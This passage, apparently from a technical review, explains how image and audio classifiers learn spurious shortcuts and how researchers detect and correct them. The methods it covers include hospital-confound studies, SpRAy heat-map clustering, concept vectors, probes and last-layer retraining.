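| ResNet-50, modern training | | | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer network | | | 65% |
| People | | | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than texture. The conclusion is plausible, but shuffling also creates edges that no ordinary photo contains, so part of the drop may occur because the images are unfamiliar, as with LIME's masked photos.

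The 2018 and 2025 results are compatible. A network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict, as in the 2018 test, yet do almost as well without texture when the shape is still there, as in the 2025 test. Some recent networks still follow texture in conflict tests. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with guidance from language followed shape more often.

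### X-rays from other hospitals

In medicine, data from another hospital can serve as a natural version of these tests, because the scanners, patients and working habits are different. A clue that only worked at the first hospital no longer helps. The studies below report the AUC, which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, and which is 0.5 for guessing.

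In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the first test. Networks could identify the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time.

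A network may perform worse at a new hospital because the patients there are harder to diagnose, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that it used a shortcut. Zech and colleagues therefore selected training X-rays so that the pneumonia rate was either equal at two hospitals or ten times higher at one of them. Training with unequal rates improved the results on held-out X-rays from those two hospitals, but not on X-rays from the third. This is much stronger evidence than the drop alone that the network was using the hospital as a clue.

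Badgeley and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, rebalanced their test data instead of using data from a new hospital. Their network detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78 on a random test set. The AUC fell to 0.67 when they chose test patients so that traits such as age no longer predicted a fracture, and to 0.52, about the same as guessing, when they also balanced hospital factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the order.

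In studies of COVID-19, the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients often came from different collections, so any trace of the collection could reveal the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that networks trained on such data were almost perfect on held-out X-rays and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. To see which features mattered, they trained a generative network to make positive X-rays look negative and negative ones look positive. This network changed the lungs, but also lettering and the borders of the images.

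### Edits made with generative models

Generative models can remove an object or change a scene without the rough edges of a pasted cut-out, but they may change more than the tester intended. Removing the snow might also change the light on the husky's fur, and either change could affect the classifier's score. Xiao and colleagues avoided generative inpainting because, as with LIME-G, an inpainter may fill a gap with whatever usually appears there, such as an insect on a flower. Wang and Lu check their edited images and discard any that still contain the feature, differ substantially in other content, or look conspicuously edited.

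Such checks can miss changes that people don't notice. Another control is to have the generative model redraw the same area but keep the suspected feature. If the score still changes, the editing itself affects it. The matching backgrounds in Xiao and colleagues' test serve the same purpose.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, used generated images to test models that answer questions about pictures. They started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o proposed spurious features that might explain the mistakes, and people reviewed the proposals. In one example, a model answers that the weather is rainy because the picture shows an umbrella, although the sun is visible. For each remaining case, they generated ten images with the feature and ten without it, and people checked the images. They kept 124 cases in which the feature lowered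 the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

On the generated images with the feature, 15 models, all since superseded, scored between 23% and 51%. They scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions, and guessing would get about 41%. The results show that the models made such mistakes, but not how often they would in normal use, because the researchers chose cases that had already fooled a model. The images with and without the umbrella came from separate descriptions, so they differ in more than the umbrella. Using ten images of each kind averages out some of those differences, but not any that regularly accompany umbrellas in the generator's output.

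Telling GPT-4o to look out for spurious features raised its accuracy on the original photos from 16% to 42%. In another test, a smaller model trained further on the generated images reached 78% accuracy on spurious features that weren't in that training, but the training made it worse on ordinary questions.

### Removing a feature partway through the network

*Inference Dynamics* examines what happens to a feature after the network has begun to process it. Wang and Lu run a classifier on two versions of a picture, one with the feature and one without. At a chosen layer of the first run, they replace the internal values at the feature's location with those from the second run, and the rest of the network finishes the calculation. They describe classifiers as continuing to use features "after they are removed", which refers to this replacement inside the network, not to deleting the feature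 from the photo.

They measure how much of the feature's effect this removes:

W = (original score − score after the replacement) / (original score − score for the image without the feature).

Suppose the waterbird score is 8 with a water background and 5 without it. If a replacement in an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, then W is 2.7/3, or 0.9. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers it only to 7.7, W is 0.1.

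Wang and Lu tested two types of network on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, which pairs cars with misleading backgrounds and objects. In 86% to 93% of cases, W fell to a low value and stayed there for several layers, typically between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. By then the feature's influence had spread to values elsewhere.

Some spreading is unavoidable because later layers combine information from the whole picture. In a vision transformer that takes its label from a separate summary token, replacing the values for image patches after the last layer can't change the label. The late drop in W is therefore less surprising than the paper's title suggests, and Wang and Lu define the drop narrowly, as a loss of control from the feature's original location. The drop is still a reason for caution with heat maps like Grad-CAM, which use the positions in a late layer, because the position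 that matters there may not be where the feature was in the photo.

The timing also affects attempts to correct a network. Wang and Lu trained a module to reconstruct the values the network would have had without the feature, and applied it before its influence spread too far. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 93.8%, compared with 85.7% when they removed the feature from the input image. The module needs a mask showing where the feature is, so someone has to identify the feature first.

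### Features that nobody can see

Testing with edited images also requires the tester to suspect a particular feature first. A classifier that ignores snow could still rely on something the tester never thought to change. In MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, Serena Booth, who worked on the experiment with randomised bird labels, says that spurious features, such as image resolution, may be imperceptible to people.

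Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found a family of such features in vision encoders, networks that convert images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Those numbers contain traces of the camera and its settings, and of processing such as JPEG compression. The traces can help predict a label because people photograph different things in different ways. In a large collection of captioned web images, for instance, football photos tend to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land.

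Stojnić and colleagues also changed the processing to test whether the traces in an encoder's numbers affect its labels. They labelled each test photo based on the labelled photos most similar to it. In one version, the test photo had the same processing as the labelled photos of the correct class, and in the other, the same processing as those of the wrong classes. Any difference in accuracy comes from the processing, because the subjects of the photos are the same in both versions.

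They then planted a shortcut by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They processed a chosen share of each class's training images with that class's settings and the rest with random settings. As the share rose, the processing had a larger effect on the labels ResNet-50 predicted. Accuracy rose on test images with the same planted pattern, which are the only images an ordinary held-out test would have used, but at high shares it fell on the original test images.

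Generated images have the same problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on images from Stable Diffusion, a generative model, and saved them all with the same JPEG settings. The network was still about as sensitive to processing as one trained on real photos. They suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training images. A generated edit could therefore change a trace that a person checking the picture wouldn't notice.

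Some remedies help with more than the problem they were meant to fix. Adding blur, colour changes and greyscale images during training made a ResNet-50 much less sensitive to both processing and camera settings. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. A correction aimed only at JPEG settings also reduced the effects of other traces, including some from the camera.

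## How can shortcuts be found without naming them first?

Tests with edited images work only for features that someone already suspects. To find other shortcuts, researchers can search a whole dataset for patterns in the classifier's behaviour and have a person judge the results. They can group the classifier's heat maps, group its mistakes, or trace a prediction back to the training images that influenced it. These methods produce candidate shortcuts, which still need testing.

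### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, searched through heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides a class score among the pixels by working backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Each unit holds a share of the score, its relevance, and passes it to the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions:

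Rᵢ = sum over j of (zᵢⱼ / total contribution to unit j) × Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributes to unit j in the next layer.

Suppose a score of 6 comes from two units, A and B, which contribute 4 and 2. Three quarters of A's input comes from pixel 1 and one quarter from pixel 2, so A passes them 3 and 1. Half of B's input comes from pixel 2 and half from pixel 3, so B passes them 1 each. The pixels end up with 3, 2 and 1, which add up to the score.

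The simple rule gives inputs extreme relevance scores when their contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 5 and −4.9, the total is 0.1, and the two inputs get 50 and −49 times the unit's relevance. Practical versions of LRP avoid this by adding a small constant to the total or by treating positive and negative contributions separately.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts heat maps into groups, so a person can look at a few examples from each group instead of studying thousands of maps one by one. It computes an LRP heat map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size (20 by 20 cells in the 2019 study), and links each map to the ones most similar to it.

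The program then counts the groups using a standard result from graph theory. Let W be a table with a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a diagonal table with each map's number of links. The matrix L = D − W has one zero eigenvalue for each group with no links to the rest. Four maps that form two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. The wide gap after the second value still indicates two groups. SpRAy looks for such gaps, and a person then inspects the groups.

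### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photos covering 20 classes of object. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the edges in small patches of each photo and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The two scored almost the same on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse photos above the others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

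The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photos had a copyright tag there from the website that supplied them, and apparently no one had noticed it in years of using the collection. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photo, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled it a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

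SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, one highlighted hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright photos and the other in wide photos. The tag probably formed two groups because resizing the maps moved it to a different place for each photo shape. Neither the photos themselves nor the neural network's maps divided in this way.

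The researchers already knew about the tag from looking through heat maps by hand, so this result only confirms that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. The neural network's heat maps for aeroplanes were a better test. They split into unusually distinct groups, and the maps in one small group highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture.

The cause was how the researchers had prepared the photos. The network accepts only square pictures, so their program shrank each photo and filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at its edge. A wide photo of a plane in flight therefore gained smooth blue strips above and below. Inspecting heat maps for all 20 classes by hand had not revealed this. To confirm that the strips affected the aeroplane score, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled them in other ways. Random noise lowered the score the most, and plain sky blue lowered it much less.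 Adding plain strips to photos without a plane raised the score. The network relied mainly on other features, but its response to the strips could cause false alarms if a camera were pointed at an empty sky.

### Grouping the mistakes

Mistakes can also point to a shortcut. In the invented wolf collection, the snow rule mislabels ten of the 200 held-out photos, five of wolves without snow and five of huskies in snow. Snow appears in all five of the mislabelled husky photos and in none of the 95 correctly labelled ones. Anyone comparing these two groups of husky photos would see the difference, even without suspecting snow beforehand.

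*Domino* (2022) automates the comparison. It represents each image with a cross-modal model, which converts pictures and text into the same kind of list of numbers, so that the numbers for a photo of a husky in snow are close to those for a phrase describing one. A statistical model then groups the images by both their content and the classifier's errors, and the method describes each group in words. Like LIME, it needs only the classifier's outputs. Its embedding and grouping steps did better than those of earlier methods in the paper's own tests.

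The paper left for later work the questions of whether people can act on the descriptions and how to find groups in which the pattern is weak. As with worst-group accuracy, a group may also contain many errors simply because its photos are hard to classify.

### Describing explanations in words

Language models can also describe what a classifier's explanations have in common. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, did this for sound. Their pipeline groups explanations instead of errors, so it doesn't need the classifier to make mistakes. It has five steps:

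1. Divide each clip into segments of a tenth of a second, mask different sets of segments, and record how the classifier's output changes.
2. Train a random forest to predict the output from the mask, and use it to rank the segments by importance. This is LIME's procedure with a different surrogate model.
3. Silence everything except the top 10% of the clip, and have six audio-language models describe what remains.
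4. For each of the six, give a language model the descriptions of 30 clips per class, and ask for five concepts that recur in that class and not in the others.
5. Keep the concepts that at least three of the six produced, and show them to a person.

To test the pipeline, the researchers chose five target sounds and, for each, a companion sound that often occurs with it, such as laughter with applause. They trained one classifier on clips in which the target always came with its companion and another on clips without the companion. They counted a shortcut as learned if the first classifier's recall, averaged over the target and the other sounds, fell significantly on test clips that lacked the companion.

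| Sound and companion | Fall in recall without the companion | Concept that pointed to the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.08 | "laughter" (5 of 6 models) |
| Car, male speech | 0.13 | "male speech" (5 of 6) |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.27 | "speaking" (4 of 6) |
| Bird, wind | 0.18 | "continuous sound" (3 of 6) |
| Dog, clock | none | none |

The pipeline clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts and produced a clue to the fourth. This is good evidence that the approach carries over from pictures to sound, at least when the shortcut is a sound with an everyday name.

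Bolaños and colleagues also report no false alarms, but only for the companions they had chosen. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the concepts included "explosion", which was a misheard burst of clapping, and "beep", which was probably music cut into short pieces. Someone who didn't know the answer would have had to investigate both. If laughter and applause overlap, the important segments will contain laughter whether or not the classifier uses it. The dog and clock pair was the only one in which the classifier ignored the companion, and a single pair can't show how often such overlap would produce a false alarm.

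### Which training images drove a prediction?

A shortcut comes from the training data, so another approach is to look for it there. Training-example influence is how much each training image affected a particular prediction. Removing the image, retraining the network and comparing the predictions measures this directly, but is far too slow to repeat for thousands of images. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from the trained network. They often pick out the same few mislabelled or odd images for many different predictions, which makes them less useful as explanations.

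*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses a simpler measure of a training image's influence on a test image, the cosine of the angle between their loss gradients. The loss gradient for a labelled image determines how a training step on that image would change each weight in the network. A cosine near 1 means a step to fit the training image would also improve the prediction for the test image, and a negative cosine means it would make that prediction worse.

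This identifies the training image but not the part of it that matters. The October 2025 paper therefore also calculates how much the influence changes with each pixel of the training image, and shows the result as a heat map over that image. The calculation is like the one behind ordinary gradient maps.

The paper's experiment with sheep and cows shows why this can help. The researchers had put a red square, the patch that Grad-CAM could not show, in the bottom right corner of the training photos of sheep but not in the test photos. For a test sheep that the network labelled a cow, the most influential training images were sheep with the square, and their heat maps concentrated on the square.

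The heat maps are the informative part of this result. The researchers had added the square to the training photos of sheep, so a list of influential sheep photos would show the square even if the network ignored it. That may partly explain why influential training images did little to help the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study, who saw whole images and gave sound and spurious classifiers the same median rating.

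One example is weak evidence, but the researchers also tested the heat maps on 1,000 pairs of training and test images from CIFAR-10. They kept only the 10% of training pixels with the most influence, blanked out the rest, and trained the network for one more step on the result. The loss on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The advantage was largest when they kept 20% of the pixels and was no longer significant at 70%.

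In another test, they put a coloured patch on a varying share of the training photos of dogs. As the share rose, the heat maps concentrated more on the patch. The network also began to label ships with a patch as dogs well before it had trouble recognising dogs without one. Adding a suspected feature to images of other classes may therefore reveal a shortcut sooner than removing it from images of its own class.

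### A comparison under difficult conditions

These demonstrations mostly used shortcuts that were easy to see and had plenty of examples. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, along with five ways to correct a network, when very few images contradicted the shortcut. They used nine datasets. Eight were two versions each of four tasks:

- squares to classify by brightness, with a background whose brightness usually matched
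- smiling and unsmiling faces, with a watermark that was usually bolder on the smiling ones
- blond and other hair, where the spurious feature was gender
- healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals, whose slides had different tints

The ninth dataset contained microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which size happens to correlate with the stage of growth. Each of the other datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing settings. The rarest combinations of label and spurious feature each had eight training images and two validation images.

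Most correction methods need group labels, which record each image's class and whether it has the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to produce these labels and got usable ones for five of the nine datasets. The labels were almost perfect for the squares. For the faces, SpRAy labeled 30 unsmiling people as having a bold watermark, but only six of them did. It failed completely on gender, which has no fixed place or simple appearance in a photo.

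Even the five successes required a lot of human help. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers plotted the heat maps as points and drew the group boundaries by hand. They knew which feature to look for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have repeated the result.

Delzer and Bender needed labels for tint and gender, but SpRAy sometimes grouped the images by other features, such as a black bar across some of the tissue slides or the background colour behind a face. Those groupings didn't suit the study, but they might have been useful to someone looking for unknown shortcuts. The black bar appeared only on healthy tissue, so a network could have learned to use it, though Delzer and Bender did not test whether theirs had.

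They then compared the corrections on a ResNet-18, a small standard network. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of examples from each group. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss. The two ClArC methods estimate how the spurious feature is represented in the network's internal values. P-ClArC then removes the feature from those values, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it.

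In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a generative model edits each image until the network changes its label, and a teacher, meant to be a human expert, decides whether the class has really changed. For example, if the network now labels a face as smiling only because the edit made a watermark bolder, the class hasn't changed. CFKD then adds the edited image to the training set with its original label, as a counterexample to the shortcut.

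The table shows the average accuracy over the four groups, averaged again over datasets.

| Correction | Group labels for training | Nine datasets, true labels | Five datasets, true labels | Same five, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | a balanced subset, usually 32 images | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | every image | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
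| P-ClArC | a representative subset | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | a representative subset | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD | none | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets, and P-ClArC was the only ClArC method that improved the network on all nine. The ranking is somewhat uncertain, because DFR works best on images kept out of the original training but here reused images that the network had mostly memorised. Group DRO, which normally trains a network from the start, was also used here to repair one that was already biased.

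In place of a human expert, Delzer and Bender also gave CFKD a teacher that few developers would have, a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. It judged four edited versions of every image, or about 4,000 pictures for most datasets. An expert could label the original 1,000 images by group with fewer decisions, but only if someone had already identified the spurious feature. CFKD's advantage is that the teacher needs to know only what the classes look like.

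The method also failed on one version of the tissue slides. Average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, while the worst group's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The edited slides looked plausible to the researchers, who could not work out why the method had failed.

The small validation sets made results less reliable for the other four methods, which used group labels there too. A group of two images can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, so a badly corrected network can look perfect by luck. RR-ClArC was affected most because it has many settings to try. With SpRAy's labels for the follicles, the version that did best on the validation images had an average group accuracy of 68.8% on the test images, lower than the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

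### Shortcuts without exceptions

None of these searches can show whether a pattern is spurious. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them and labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". SpRAy can show that the heat maps highlight the water, but whether this is a fault depends on whether the classifier will be used in a harbour or a dry dock. Some patterns are also hard to identify. If a group of heat maps highlights the whole picture, the classifier could be relying on tint, sharpness or JPEG settings, and the maps would look much the same in each case.

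A shortcut with no exceptions is even harder to find. Suppose all 500 wolves in the invented collection stand in snow and none of the huskies do. The snow rule then labels every held-out photo correctly, so there are no mistakes to group. The heat maps for the wolves may all highlight snow, but they would form one large group, just as they might if they all highlighted wolves. The clustering would not single out the snow, though a person who looked at a few maps could still notice it.

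Tracing training images is less restricted, because the exception can be in the test data. The network in the sheep experiment could learn the red square from training photos that all had it, and its mistakes appeared because the test photos lacked it. CFKD can make the missing exceptions itself. Delzer and Bender cite earlier work in which it reduced a network's bias even when the training data contained no exceptions. But the generative model learns from the same biased photos, so it may be unable to generate a convincing image of a wolf on grass. In that case, someone has to collect photos from elsewhere.

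## What do a network's internal features show?

If every wolf in a collection of photos stands in snow, the photos can't show whether a classifier relies on the wolf or the snow. Researchers can also examine the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a photo. These may represent the wolf's muzzle even if the label depends only on the snow, so finding out what a layer represents and finding out what the network uses require different kinds of tests.

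### Represented or used?

Consider an invented network whose last hidden layer has three units, or neurons. Unit m is 1 when a wolf's muzzle is visible, s is 1 when there is snow, and t is 1 when there are trees. Otherwise they are 0. The network outputs "wolf" when this score is above 0:

score = 0.5m + 2s + 0t − 1.2.

| Photo | Original score | With s set to 0 | With s set to its average, 0.5 |
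|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 1.3 (wolf) | −0.7 (husky) | 0.3 (wolf) |
| Wolf without snow | −0.7 (husky) | −0.7 (husky) | 0.3 (wolf) |
| Husky in snow | 0.8 (wolf) | −1.2 (husky) | −0.2 (husky) |
| Husky without snow | −1.2 (husky) | −1.2 (husky) | −0.2 (husky) |

The layer represents the muzzle, the snow and the trees perfectly, but the original labels depend only on the snow. The muzzle changes the score but never the label, and the trees affect neither.

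The last two columns are ablations, which remove or neutralise one internal part of a network. Both show that the labels depend on s. When s is set to 0, the network labels every photo a husky, as if it could recognise nothing but snow. When s is set to its average, the small contribution from the muzzle is enough to get all four labels right. The replacement value matters for the same reason that the replacement image matters in LIME.

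### Probes and control tasks

In a real network, nobody knows beforehand what the units stand for, and a property may be spread over many of them. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from one layer's activations. To probe for snow, they run labelled photos through the network without changing it, record the layer's activations a, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·a + b is positive for photos with snow and negative for the rest. They then test the probe on new photos.

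If a linear probe is highly accurate on new photos, a weighted sum of the layer's values is enough to tell whether there is snow. The pixels already contained that information, but the probe shows that the network has put it in a form that is easy to read.

The probe may also learn the distinction itself instead of finding it in the network. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 values in its last hidden layer, and with that many inputs a linear probe can fit almost any yes-or-no labelling of 2,049 training photos. Testing on new photos can show that a probe has memorised individual photos, but not that it has memorised which categories count as a yes. For example, the birds in Waterbirds belong to 200 species, and the species determines whether a bird counts as a waterbird. A probe could pick up the species from the layer and learn for itself which species are waterbirds.

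Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this, which they developed for language models. A control task gives each word a random label and uses that label wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always count as a noun. The layer has no reason to represent these labels, so the probe has to learn them. The probe's selectivity is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

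For the birds, the control would label each species by coin toss. If a probe gets 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and it may have memorized a label for each species. If it gets 60% on the random labels, its selectivity is 35 points, and more of its accuracy on the real labels can be attributed to the layer. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy when identifying parts of speech.

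A control task has to give each word or species one random label, rather than labelling each example separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task simply as random labels for inputs. If each photo's label came from a separate coin toss, any probe would get about 50% on new photos, and the control would not test whether the probe can memorise categories. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) avoids this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and then relabelling the whole text to match.

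*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in a real sentence but always has the same label in the control task, so the best model for the control task just memorises each word's label. High selectivity may therefore mean only that a probe is bad at memorising.

A control can also test whether one specific confounding factor explains a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of two language models' internal states would recover the right answer when transplanted into another run. States from early in the models' reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. As one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position.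 All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

The same control would suit Waterbirds. Shuffling the bird labels among photos with the same background preserves the labels' link to water but breaks their link to the birds. A probe that uses only the water would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels.

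Even a probe that passes every control doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. In the invented network, a probe for trees would be perfect, yet the trees have a weight of 0. To test for use, a researcher can remove the probe's direction from the activations,

a′ = a − (a·v)v,

where v is w scaled to length 1, and let the rest of the network finish the calculation. Removing a random direction as well shows how much of any change comes from disturbing the layer. A changed label is good evidence of use, although the direction may also contain something that goes with snow, such as brightness. An unchanged label is weaker evidence, because the network may represent snow a second time in another direction.

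### Concept vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues combined a probe with a gradient in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), which describes testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user collects pictures that show a concept, such as snow, and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations in one layer. The concept vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets, pointing towards the snow pictures.

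Let F(a) be the wolf score as a function of the layer's activations. The directional derivative measures how fast the score rises as the activations move towards the concept:

S(x) = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [F(a + εv) − F(a)] / ε = ∇F(a)·v,

where a is the layer's activations for photo x and ∇F is the gradient. The TCAV score for snow and "wolf" is the share of wolf photos with S(x) above 0.

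Suppose the layer has two units, v is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four wolf photos.

| Wolf photo | Gradient of the wolf score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1.0) | −0.30 + 0.80 = 0.50 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44 |
| 4 | (−1.0, 0.5) | −0.60 + 0.40 = −0.20 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. For photo 1, moving the activations by 0.1 towards snow would raise the wolf score by about 0.1.

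The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the gradients, so it would still be 0.75 if every gradient in the table were a thousand times smaller, even though snow would then hardly matter. A meaningless vector can also score highly. When a layer feeds directly into the class scores through a weighted sum, the gradient is the same for every photo, so almost any vector gets a score of exactly 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many sets of random pictures and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

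TCAV's developers tested it on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. They trained some networks on accurate captions and others on captions that were often wrong. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out how much it depended on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. People who looked at heat maps from the same networks correctly judged whether the caption or the picture mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

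The user still has to think of the concept first. Even when shown the right concepts, participants in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study clearly rejected the spurious classifier only when warned. The vector also depends on the example pictures. If the snow pictures are brighter than the random ones, the vector may represent brightness. Adding bright pictures without snow to the random set would help separate snow from brightness.

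### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a standard image classifier is a weighted sum, so it is easy to replace without changing the rest of the network. In the invented network, fitting new weights to photos in which snow is independent of the animal could give 2m − 1, which labels all four kinds of photo correctly.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tried this on real networks in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained ResNet-50 networks normally on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature was gender. They then refitted only the last layer, using validation images balanced across the four groups. This method, called deep feature reweighting (DFR), is one of the corrections that Delzer and Bender compared.

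| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points. The earlier layers must already have contained most of the information needed to recognise the birds and the hair. In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test images. A network trained on the original images did about as well on these as one trained only on birds without backgrounds.

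The networks were trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, before they were trained on Waterbirds. Some of the bird features may therefore come from ImageNet, so the result is weaker evidence about a network trained only on the biased photos.

DFR also needs a large enough balanced set of images. The two smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced set drawn from it contains about 530. Delzer and Bender usually had only 32, which may be one reason DFR helped less in their comparison.

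The original Waterbirds network had not learned the right rule, because its labels followed the background too often, but it had learned features from which a better rule could be built. If the last layer relies on the wrong features, a developer may be able to repair the network by refitting a few thousand weights. That won't work if the earlier layers never learned to tell the birds apart, in which case the developer has to train the network further, perhaps with new photos.

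A last layer refitted on balanced data is a linear probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it becomes part of the classifier, so the new classifier uses the information the probe extracts.

### Which neurons carry the spurious feature?

Refitting works best when the bird and the water are easy to separate within the layer. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) examines this separation with the neuron spurious score, which measures how strongly a neuron depends on spurious features. It compares convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them, using methods suited to each design. Spurious features were only partly separated from the others, and the degree of separation depended on the design.

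The paper also concludes that existing corrections rest on incomplete assumptions. Partial separation can cause trouble. For example, if a neuron's value is 0.7 times the evidence for a waterbird plus 0.3 times the evidence for water, deleting the neuron removes more of the evidence for the bird than for the water, and keeping it preserves the shortcut.

An earlier method, *DiG-IN* (2023), judged neurons by which part of an image activated them. It used a generative model to make pictures that activate a neuron, outlined the object in each one, and drew a heat map of the areas that drove the neuron. If most of the heat fell outside the object, it classed the neuron as spurious. The measure separated four neurons believed to be spurious from four believed to respond to the object, with some allowance for the possibility that the generator adds whatever activates the neuron to the background.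 But it would miss a spurious feature on the object itself, such as a collar on every husky.

### Sparse autoencoders

Both of these methods treat the neuron as the basic unit, but a neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example, which Anthropic (2023) cites, is a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so combinations could represent many more concepts than single neurons could.

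A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list,

a ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … ,

where each dᵢ is a direction called a feature, zᵢ ≥ 0 is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty, commonly λ times the sum of the zᵢ, so that most features are 0 for any given image. People then look at the images that activate a feature most and give it a name.

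To ablate a feature, a researcher subtracts its contribution, zᵢdᵢ, and runs the rest of the network. Suppose a layer of two neurons has a snow feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a fur feature in the direction (1, 0). If b is 0 and the snow feature is active at 2 and the fur feature at 1, then the activations are (2.2, 1.6). Subtracting the snow feature's contribution, (1.2, 1.6), leaves (1, 0). Setting either neuron to 0 instead would remove only part of the snow feature's contribution.

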